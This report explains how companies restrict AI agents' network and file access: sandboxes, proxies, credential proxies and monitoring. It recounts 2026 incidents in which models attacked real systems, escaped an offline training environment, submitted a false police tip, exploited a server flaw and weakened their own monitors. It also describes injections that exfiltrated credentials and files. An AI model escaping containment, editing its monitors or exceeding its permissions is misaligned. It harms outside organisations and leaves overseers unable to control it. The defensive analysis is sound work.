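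Finally, the benchmarks don't measure the work of maintaining a policy. Iyer and Babu had two people label the risk of every tool on their list, and used the higher level whenever the two disagreed. A company would have to repeat some of this work whenever a supplier changes a tool. AgenTRIM can compile the list of tools automatically, and it missed only 0.3% of the tools in 500 test agents, but somebody still has to decide whether, say, reading medical records counts as high-risk. Doing this work carefully by hand may be worthwhile. On another benchmark, ASB, handwritten rules let through no attacks, while Progent's automatic policies let through 3.9%, mostly because the malicious tools closely resembled legitimate ones.

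### When a restriction pays for itself

A simple calculation can help to decide whether a restriction is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a task carries an attack, *L* the loss from a successful attack, and *V* the value of a completed task. Without the restriction, the attack success rate is *a*0 and the completion rate is *u*0. With it, they are *a*1 and *u*1. The average value of a task is then:

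- without the restriction: *u*0 × *V* − *p* × *a*0 × *L*
- with the restriction: *u*1 × *V* − *p* × *a*1 × *L*

The restriction pays if the second amount is larger, which is the case when:

*p* × (*a*0 − *a*1) × *L* > (*u*0 − *u*1) × *V*

The left side is the loss from attacks the restriction prevents, and the right side is the value of the work it stops the agent from completing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and that a restriction reduces the attack success rate from 0.40 to 0.05 and the task completion rate from 0.80 to 0.72. If a completed task is worth $5, the restriction costs 0.08 × $5 = $0.40 per task in lost work and prevents 0.001 × 0.35 = 0.00035 successful attacks per task. The restriction is worth its cost if the average loss from a successful attack is more than $0.40 / 0.00035, or about $1,143.

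The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of tasks that carry an attack | Break-even loss (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $114,286 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $11,429 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,143 |
| 1 in 100 | $114 |
| 1 in 10 | $11 |

This share is also the hardest number to estimate. It should be close to zero for an agent that reads only files its user wrote, and much higher for one that reads email from the public. It can change quickly, because attackers will put more effort into injections if they find agents worth attacking.

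Other assumptions also affect the result, though less. If attackers learn to get around the restriction and their success rate against it rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the break-even loss at one attack in 1,000 increases from $1,143 to $4,000. With the rates Betser and colleagues measured when they reran the tool filter, and the same illustrative *p* and *V*, the break-even loss is about $2,107. AgenTRIM increased the completion rate in their tests, so by this formula it would be worth using even if attacks did no harm.

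That last result shows that the formula omits some costs, including those of running and maintaining the restriction. Debenedetti and colleagues paid about $35 to run all 629 test cases on GPT-4o, or nearly 6 cents each. If AgenTRIM doubled a cost of 6 cents per task and had no effect on completion, it would save money only when a successful attack cost more than about $273, again assuming one attack in 1,000 tasks. If staff also spent $2,000 maintaining a policy that covers 10,000 tasks, that would add 20 cents to each task and, in the main example, raise the break-even loss from $1,143 to $1,714.

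The formula also counts every failed task as a loss of its full value, which overstates the cost of restrictions, since a person may be able to finish the work at modest extra expense. It understates their benefit by leaving out the agent's own mistakes and overreach, which many restrictions also limit, and any harm to people outside the company not included in *L*. It also uses an average loss. A single injection on a popular web page could reach thousands of agents on the same day, and a company that couldn't survive such a day should be willing to pay for more protection than the formula implies.

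It makes sense to do the calculation separately for each type of work, because both the risk and the possible loss vary so much between tasks. The restriction in the main example costs 40 cents per task. If an agent that pays invoices from outside suppliers faces one attack in 10,000 tasks, with a loss of $50,000, the restriction is worth $1.75 per task, so the company should use it. If an agent that summarises the company's own meeting notes faces one attack in a million tasks, with a loss of $1,000, the restriction is worth less than a tenth of a cent per task.

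## How is an agent's access to the internet and outside services limited?

Many of the most damaging attacks on an agent end with data such as customer records or a password leaving the company. Limits on outside connections, known as egress control, can prevent this even when the model has been completely fooled. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files the agent can read work in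 such a case.

A developer can cut off an agent's network access completely or limit it to certain addresses, to reading only, or to certain operations at a service. The developer can also give the agent access to a service through credentials that the agent never holds.

### The Codex sandbox, with no network

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex limits the file and network access of the commands it runs on macOS, Linux and Windows. According to OpenAI's account of building the Windows version, by default these commands can read files almost anywhere on the computer, can write only in the workspace (the folder where the developer started Codex), and cannot connect to the internet.

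However, OpenAI keeps the workspace folders `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only. These folders hold the project's history and settings for agents. Without this protection, an agent could change the settings that govern its next session.

Reading access is broad because commands need many files outside the project, including the compiler, the package installer and the system's own libraries. A developer can deny reading everywhere except a minimal set of system folders, and OpenAI provides a profile that does this, though an unusual tool may then fail. Broad reading is much less dangerous while the network is off, because a command that finds a password cannot send it anywhere. But whatever a command prints goes into the prompt, which the harness sends to the model over its own connection. The developer should therefore also deny read access to any file that must never leave the computer.

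Without network access, the agent in the library example can still read the program, edit it and run tests that use only local files. It can't download datekit 3.0, upload the finished branch or open the proposal. Any test that contacts an outside service will also fail, and the failure can look like a fault in the new version.

An agent can still do harm with the network off. It can delete or spoil anything it has write access to. It can also change a script that somebody later runs outside the sandbox with full permissions, so OpenAI advises developers to treat edits to scripts and build steps as sensitive. The sandbox doesn't automatically cover MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard), but Bolin includes an example of running one inside it.

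### Opening the network to certain addresses

A proxy is a program that passes on network requests for other programs. If the sandbox lets commands reach the internet only through a proxy, the developer can give the proxy a list of permitted domains, such as a package registry's, and it will refuse requests to any others. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes of this design. The agent runs on the user's computer but sends its commands to a separate Linux system, which has no network access until the user adds addresses to the proxy's list. Willison and his colleagues considered putting the whole agent inside the sandbox, but they kept it outside so that it couldn't modify itself and the boundary would be easier to audit.

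In Codex, a rule for an exact address doesn't cover its subdomains, and a rule that blocks an address always overrides one that allows it. The proxy also blocks addresses on the computer itself and on private networks unless the developer makes an exception. These defaults are sensible, but they apply only when the proxy is on, and it is off by default. Network access has a separate switch, so a developer who turns on only the network to let the installer reach the registry gives every command unrestricted access to the internet.

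A list of domain names also depends on the system that translates names into network addresses, and an attacker who controls a name can change the address it points to. Codex checks for this before it connects. OpenAI says the check reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Where such attacks are a concern, it recommends additional limits at a lower level of the network.

### Three ways to download a library

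With a full block, someone has to download datekit 3.0 before the agent starts. The cloud version of Codex automates this with a setup phase, which has network access and installs the packages the developer has specified. The agent then works offline by default, and OpenAI removes stored secrets before it starts. This suits the library update, because the developer already knows which version to install, but the agent will get stuck if it needs another package partway through. The setup phase also needs care, because installing a package can run the package's code while both the network and the secrets are available.

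A company can block an agent from public package registries and have it install packages from a mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He has found that most allowlists fail at package installs because companies end up permitting the public registries. These registries accept packages from almost anyone, so an agent that can reach them can download code written by strangers. Thakker thinks a mirror removes most of this risk, and it gives the company one place to hold back new releases until somebody has reviewed them.

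The remaining option is a domain allowlist that includes the public registry. It takes a minute to set up and gives the agent every new version immediately. The University of Cambridge suggests that its developers start with a similar network profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else, which they can then widen for each project.

| | Full block | Package mirror | Domain allowlist |
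|---|---|---|---|
| Where datekit 3.0 comes from | A person or a setup phase installs it first | The company's own copy | The public registry |
| If the agent needs another package | The work stops | It works if the mirror has the package | It works |
| Where commands can send data | Nowhere | A server that the company controls | Every service on the list |
| Chance to review a release first | Yes, during setup | Yes, once for all projects | No, unless someone adds a separate check |
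| Main cost | Preparing each task | Running and updating the mirror | Reviewing the list, and more risk |

None of these options makes datekit 3.0 itself safe, because the tests run its code however it was obtained. If that code is malicious, it could damage the workspace under a full block but not send anything out. Under a domain allowlist, it could also contact every service on the list.

A company that already runs a mirror should use it, because the agent can then install what it needs without connecting to servers outside the company. A developer working alone probably can't justify running a mirror and would do better to install datekit before turning the network off. Either way, the finished branch still has to reach the site that hosts the repository. The developer can allow access to that one address or, for such a small task, upload the branch by hand.

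### What an approved address allows

A domain allowlist limits which servers an agent can contact, but not what it can do there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on the list. Those servers also accept file uploads to any customer's account. A malicious file in the user's folder got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the request because the destination was approved.

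Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an agent's list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", which permits everything that anyone can do through that domain. It fixed this overly broad access by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the current session's own credential.

GitLab, which hosts code repositories and sells agents that work on them, identifies a related weakness in allowlists, as reported by InfoQ (2026). An agent that takes over an allowed service can use that service's connections to reach systems that are not on the list. This applies to package mirrors too. A mirror appears on the list as one internal address, but it has to download packages from somewhere, so the company should restrict the mirror's connections as carefully as the agent's.

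An agent can be limited to reading from approved addresses. Each web request uses a method, such as GET to fetch a page or POST to submit data. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limited mode in Codex that allows only methods meant for reading, even to permitted domains, and turns off a type of connection whose contents the proxy can't inspect. In this mode, the agent could read datekit's documentation but couldn't post a question on its forum.

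However, as Willison's examples showed, an agent can leak data just by opening a page. Thakker told Help Net Security that he doesn't think this problem can be solved at the network level and wouldn't rely on inspecting the traffic. He would rather design the system so that an agent that has read untrusted content needs somebody's approval to send data out, which is close to Meta's Rule of Two.

Another option is to give the agent stored copies of web pages. Web search in Codex works this way by default, using an index of results that OpenAI maintains. Codex doesn't contact the site at the time of the search, so the site's owner can't prepare a special page for the visiting agent or learn anything from the request. A stored page can still contain an injection, and OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted. It may also be out of date. If datekit 3.0 came out yesterday, the index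 might not yet include its release notes. (Stored content has a role in training as well, in the "offline world" that the next section covers.)

The default changes to live results when a user gives Codex full access to the computer. This is convenient for the user but less safe, because the agent becomes more exposed to hostile pages and at the same time loses the sandbox that would have limited the damage.

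### Limits on single operations

A list of allowed domains can't distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 one at the same service. That requires software between the agent and the service that checks the details of each operation. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon's cloud company AWS, does this and also takes the agent's earlier actions into account. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the sandbox is still a developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips.

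Strands Box runs the agent in an operating-system sandbox with four exits, one each for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic. At each exit, a program blocks any action that isn't permitted by a rule written in a language called Dogwood. All four exits record actions in one shared history, so a rule can depend on earlier actions, even ones that used a different tool. For example, a company could block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

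Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, gives other examples, such as capping a payment service at $100 a day or letting an agent upload code only after the tests pass. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to a Slack channel three times in ten minutes. When it tries a fourth time, the refusal includes the rule, so the agent can wait. An unexplained error might lead it to look for another way to post.

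These rules can express restrictions that a fixed allowlist can't. The customer-data rule cuts off network access when the agent would otherwise have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, so the agent can use the network until then. But the rule can also cause a false denial hours later. If the agent opened a customer's file early on to understand a bug, it couldn't download datekit afterwards, and the developer would have to start a new session. A rule also depends on the event it checks being reliable. If the agent can delete a failing test, a passing test run is weak evidence that the code works.

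If the developer gives the agent direct access to certain files, the operating system still blocks direct access to any others, but the rules don't apply to those files and the history doesn't record their use. The customer-data rule would therefore have no effect if someone had put the customer folder on the list of files the agent can access directly.

Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box has more code that users need to trust than simpler sandboxes do, including complicated parts such as interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote Strands Box in Rust, a programming language that prevents some common memory errors, and tested it extensively. Anthropic's experience suggests that the worry is justified, because the mature isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it had built itself failed in the Cowork case.

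Brooker also concedes that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write. He answers that the best coding agents already write them well, and that AWS supplies a skill to help them. That saves effort, but somebody still has to confirm that a rule does what the company wants, which is difficult if they find the language hard to read.

### Credentials the agent never holds

To upload the finished branch, the agent needs a credential for the site that hosts the repository. If the credential is in a file or setting the agent can read, an attacker who hijacks the agent can copy it and use it from another computer long after the task ends.

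A credential proxy prevents the agent from copying the real key. The agent receives a placeholder, which is worthless anywhere else, and includes it in its request. A proxy outside the sandbox then replaces the placeholder with the real key. In the open-source sandbox that Help Net Security's *Nono* describes, the proxy fetches the key from secure storage, such as the operating system's password store, and adds it only to requests for the approved service. Strands Box and Willison's prototypes use the same method. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the web version of Claude Code also keeps the credentials for code repositories outside its sandbox.

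An agent can still use a key that it can't see. Thakker warned in Help Net Security that a proxy which adds a credential to whatever request the agent makes is a confused deputy, the problem Hardy found in the compiler. The proxy therefore needs its own list of allowed destinations and has to identify which agent sent each request. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which one did the damage. Keeping the real key in a vault on the agent's own machine doesn't protect it.

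An agent's credentials can also be made to expire quickly. A stolen key that expires after an hour still works until then, but is of little use the next day. Anthropic gives Cowork's sandbox a token with reduced permissions for each session, and can cancel it without affecting the user's own login. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that the cloud version of Codex can also work with temporary credentials. Thakker recommends combining short lifetimes with a proxy, and adds that a short-lived token is no improvement if the agent can also read the long-lived one that renews it.

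For the library update, the proxy could hold a token that works only for this repository and expires after two hours, the time limit in the datekit policy. The repository's settings should forbid direct changes to the main branch, so that these changes stay blocked even if the proxy has a fault.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

In January 2026, the team at the chip company NVIDIA that tests AI systems by attacking them published a list of controls for coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory and recommends several more. The default Codex sandbox meets them to different degrees:

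| Control | NVIDIA's view | Codex's default on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known-good addresses | Required | Network off |
| Block writing outside the workspace | Required | Yes, unless the user approves an exception |
| Block writing to agents' configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Partly: three folders in the workspace are read-only |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | No |
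| Put the whole coding program and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | No, only the commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel, the core of the operating system | Recommended | No, on macOS and Linux |

Two of the three mandatory controls concern files, because network limits depend on them. Some files run automatically when a user opens a terminal or starts an agent, often outside any sandbox. If the agent can edit one of those files, the code it adds may later run with no network limits. NVIDIA therefore wants only the user to be able to change an agent's configuration, by hand, with no option to approve changes the agent proposes. This includes the standing instruction files that many projects keep for agents, which aren't on Codex's list of protected folders.

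NVIDIA also recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach, clearing out old sandboxes before code and credentials accumulate in them, and asking the user every time an action would break the isolation. One approval shouldn't cover later actions. To keep these requests rare, the guidance has four tiers:

1. The company forbids access to critical files, and no user can override this.
2. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files.
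3. The company permits specific exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. Everything else requires approval case by case.

A separate kernel usually means a virtual machine, which behaves like a second computer inside the first. This gives strong isolation, but Anthropic found that companies' security software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing in its virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic runs Claude Code in a lighter sandbox, with defaults much like those of Codex. This sandbox also reduced the number of approval requests.

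### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab's agents can run as automated jobs on a company's servers. A sandbox checks each network request against the permitted domains and lets the job write only to its working folder and a temporary one. The sandbox starts only if the job's image (its set of installed programs) includes it and the server grants certain privileges. If either is missing, the job normally runs without the sandbox and records a one-line warning in its log, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. People have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeds, so a company could run unprotected agents for months without knowing.

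GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead. An administrator has to turn it on, and individual projects can't override it. GitLab still doesn't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own image or setup script, because the setting relies on finding the sandbox program in the job, and those projects control where that program comes from. For custom images, GitLab suggests using network rules on the server instead. These rules don't depend on anything inside the job.

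OpenAI's Codex is stricter by default and refuses to run a command when it can't enforce the chosen policy. This is clearly the better default for security, but it means a sandbox failure can cause an outage. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, originally ran the entire agent in a virtual machine, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and left only its code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the fault.

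A GitLab job can also do risky work before its sandbox starts. If the developer puts the datekit installation in the project's setup script, it runs outside the sandbox, where it can access the tokens of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can therefore affect what runs under a colleague's identity. GitLab advises projects to keep these scripts short and require a security reviewer to approve changes to them. The sandbox covers only these jobs, and GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* states that it doesn't apply to agents in a developer's editor or command line, or to GitLab's chat agent.

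A job can succeed even if the sandbox is off, so GitLab explains how to set up a test job that prints evidence of what the sandbox enforces. A company should probably repeat the test whenever it changes the image, the server or the list of permitted domains.

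## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic cut their own models off from the internet?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic applied egress control to models still in their laboratories. These models can be riskier than the products companies later build from them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and both companies ran some tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agents got past network limits in July and again in September, and Anthropic found that Claude models had been acting on real websites during tests.

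The restrictions that followed differed considerably in scope. In the table, a frontier model is one of a company's most advanced models, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards that shape its later behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Frontier models' inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | Inference that did neither |
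| 23 July | Anthropic | All cybersecurity evaluations | Other evaluations |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| September, after an incident on the 20th | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for the most capable models | Inference without tools, by implication |
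| 9 October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Evaluations that run offline |
| Explained on 23 October | OpenAI | Live internet access in all frontier training | Training on stored web content |

### OpenAI's first restrictions

In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, was mainly responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

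OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately paused frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. This was close to strict inference-only operation, in which a model has fixed weights and no tools. However, the wording apparently still allowed tools that neither executed code nor accessed the internet, such as one that looked up a word in a fixed list.

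OpenAI relaxed this restriction in stages. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload (a job running on the cluster) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI set the strictest requirements for cybersecurity work and for Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. Many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

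The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate measure that gave OpenAI time to strengthen these environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August.

Under the new security requirements, a single compromised workload or supporting service should not be enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring hadn't previously covered all training and inference with tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement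 learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as Sol, and for all of Astra's inference with tools.

### The September halt

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its incident report as quoted by the Press Trust of India.

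This wording doesn't fully settle what stopped. The list omits inference without tools, so a model could presumably still answer questions that way, but this is never stated. "With tool-use" might apply to training and evaluation as well as inference, in which case training a model only to write text would also have been exempt. "Defined broadly" suggests that OpenAI wanted to include borderline cases, such as a script that runs whatever code a model writes, but the phrase doesn't specify which ones.

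The incident also tested the monitoring that OpenAI had described in August, with mixed results. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the model got its first answer from outside, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for almost two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. Under the August procedure, it should have stopped much sooner unless staff had ruled out a real problem. The alert came fast enough to be useful, so the weak point was the human response.

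Anthropic had already built a more automatic response. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

While its training was paused, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presented this as a goal, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as those industries are about their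 own risks.

OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning and inference on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days by Clubic's count. It did not resume training the model that had reached the internet.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's July incident prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had accessed the internet. The incidents it disclosed a week later involved three models, and the earliest incident was in April.

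Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports. Claude then attacked real organisations' systems. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked one company's website in four runs. All the cases occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner built.

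The statement in the prompt didn't restrict anything, and it may have made the attacks more likely, since there is less reason to avoid attacking targets that appear to be simulated. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment could probably have revealed the fault beforehand. GitLab recommends this kind of check for its sandbox, and it takes much less work than reviewing millions of transcripts afterwards.

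Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Forms that Claude should not have submitted

Anthropic then extended its review beyond cybersecurity to evaluations in which Claude used the web for ordinary tasks, and reported the results on 9 October. The cases were less serious than the earlier attacks but are more relevant to everyday agents, because nobody had asked Claude to attack anything.

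Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was supposed to fill in an online form and stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that two government bodies charge for.

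Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of giving up on a task. Agents in ToolPrivBench similarly often switched to more powerful tools after an ordinary one returned an error. Anthropic attributes some of Claude's behaviour to faulty training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and it is fixing or removing those environments. Haiku's form submission was a simpler problem, because the model was apparently trying to comply but misjudged which click was final.

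The case that attracted most attention occurred on 18 July, when Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It didn't break its instructions, which prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. As denylists often do, the prompt left out an action that its writer hadn't thought of. Anthropic believes that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis might change this view.

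The police department's software marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It also abandoned some public evaluations or moved them offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The cut-off wouldn't have prevented every case in the report, because it applies only to evaluations, and in one of the two cases involving paid data, a researcher at the company was using Mythos 5 for internal work. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic plans to move agents used for such work to central infrastructure with stronger isolation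 and more frequent monitoring.

### The offline world

OpenAI's restriction covers training, which is harder to do offline than a single test because the model has to learn to use the web. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had built an "offline world", a stored version of the web in which models can practise browsing, searching and using applications.

OpenAI had already taken its frontier models off the live internet, at least officially, when one of them got back on in September, though many news reports presented the restriction as new. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that the model found a way out of the offline world in which it was running. OpenAI then strengthened the containment around that world.

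A model in training still has a browser, computer-use tools and a place to run code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. These tools work inside a closed environment, and the model can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

The isolation has exceptions. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still need it. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some monitoring and testing processes require outside connections. OpenAI has since described its network barriers as cutting the whole cluster off from the internet. Most likely, the barriers block the models while certain approved systems keep a controlled connection, but OpenAI has to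 secure each of those connections.

Before restarting training, OpenAI used teams of agents, powered by its strongest cybersecurity models, to search the environment for weaknesses. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens and found flaws, including previously unknown ones in software that other organisations also use. OpenAI fixed the flaws and contributed the fixes to several open-source projects.

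It reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A difficult route might remain, or one that would set off an alarm, so safety still depends on the alarm working and somebody reacting in time. September's slow response is one reason to doubt that this will happen. Another is that two OpenAI agents doing internal programming work weakened the monitoring themselves in early October, as Clubic reports. OpenAI found that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. These agents were not in training, but a monitor that an agent can edit would be a poor backup for a sandbox during training too.

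The restriction was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) repeated that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI also continues to use its strongest models to attack its own containment, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

### How much the evidence shows

Most of this history comes from the two companies, which decide what to investigate and how to describe it. Outsiders have confirmed a few parts. The Philadelphia police published their own account of the tip. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. But Anthropic didn't name most of the affected organisations, at their request, so other researchers can't easily check its judgement that the real-world impact was minimal.

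The delays also make the number of known cases hard to interpret. Some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from April until July, and something going wrong at another company prompted the search that found them. The count depends on how hard somebody has looked, so it may rise after a restriction simply because the company has started checking.

Anthropic's September review found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The denominator is probably misleading, since many of those transcripts may come from models that had no tools or no internet connection to misuse. One case also covered several runs. The useful figure would be the share of runs with internet access in which a model did something unauthorised, which can't be calculated from a count of all transcripts. The review was also looking for particular kinds of serious incident, and the wider search reported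 in October found many smaller ones.

Anthropic says that its new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour stopped all the cases reported in October. But the developers knew about these cases when they tested the tools, so the result is a poor guide to how the tools would handle a new kind of mistake. It also doesn't show how many legitimate actions they would block.

Neither company seems to have published a comparison that isolates the effect of removing internet access. OpenAI changed its sandboxes, monitoring and alignment training in the same few months, so if its models cause fewer incidents in 2027, it will be difficult to tell which change caused the drop. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks with live and stored pages, under the same monitoring, and measure how often it tried to exceed its permissions and how well it did the work. Using live pages would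 carry some risk, but a company could reduce it by using its own websites.

The case for the restriction doesn't depend entirely on such an experiment, because a model with no working connection can't submit a form to a police department, however it was trained. The main uncertainty is whether the connection is really closed. In both companies' incidents, people believed a model was offline when it wasn't.

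### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't said how much the delays cost, but it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, then frontier training for 11 days, and kept some workloads paused for longer. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

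OpenAI estimated in August that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The company has also permanently set aside computing power for the repeated attacks on its own containment.

Physical isolation would be far more burdensome. In UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that separating the data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He doubts that the security benefits would justify this burden for a company that accepted it alone. Competitors that kept their remote access would be able to work faster than such a company.

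OpenAI avoided most of this burden by isolating the models and not the staff, who still run their experiments remotely. The compromise is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of physical isolation, which is that a wrong setting can't connect a computer that has no cable. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also cited by UNN, said settings are so hard to control because training runs need access to many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments. That is a good reason not to simply unplug the models, but it is also a reason to expect more configuration mistakes and to test the isolation after every significant change instead of relying on the original design.

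### Whether offline training can produce useful agents

Another objection is that training on stored pages may make a model a worse agent. OpenAI sells agents such as Dots, which browse the web and operate applications for their users, and those agents must handle live websites that change, fail or are designed to deceive them. According to TechCrunch, as cited by UNN, nobody yet knows how well OpenAI's approach will work compared with training on the open internet.

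OpenAI replies that training doesn't need live access, because the offline world teaches the same skills. This is plausible for searching and reading. Stored pages even make scores easier to compare, since every attempt at a task starts from the same material. The argument is less convincing for tasks in which the website has to respond. To teach a model to book a hotel, OpenAI has to simulate the booking system, including its errors and confirmation pages, and the model will learn whatever the simulation gets wrong. Haiku's repeated submissions show how much can depend on whether a model expects another page.

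Training in a simulation could also make a model less safe. A form submitted in the offline world affects nobody outside it, so unless the training penalises careless submissions, the model may learn that they are harmless and make them on real sites too. Anthropic's earlier incidents, in which Claude attacked real systems after being told they were simulated, suggest that mistaking real systems for simulated ones can be dangerous. OpenAI could reduce the risk by scoring every action in the offline world as if it were real. It says it has extended its alignment training to more behaviours that could cause harm in outside systems.

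Offline training also means that a model doesn't use the live web until the company's employees or customers are using the model. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gets wider access. A safety review comes before each new stage. The weakness of this plan is that reviewers have to predict how a model will behave on live websites largely from how it behaved on copies.

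### When the models may go back online

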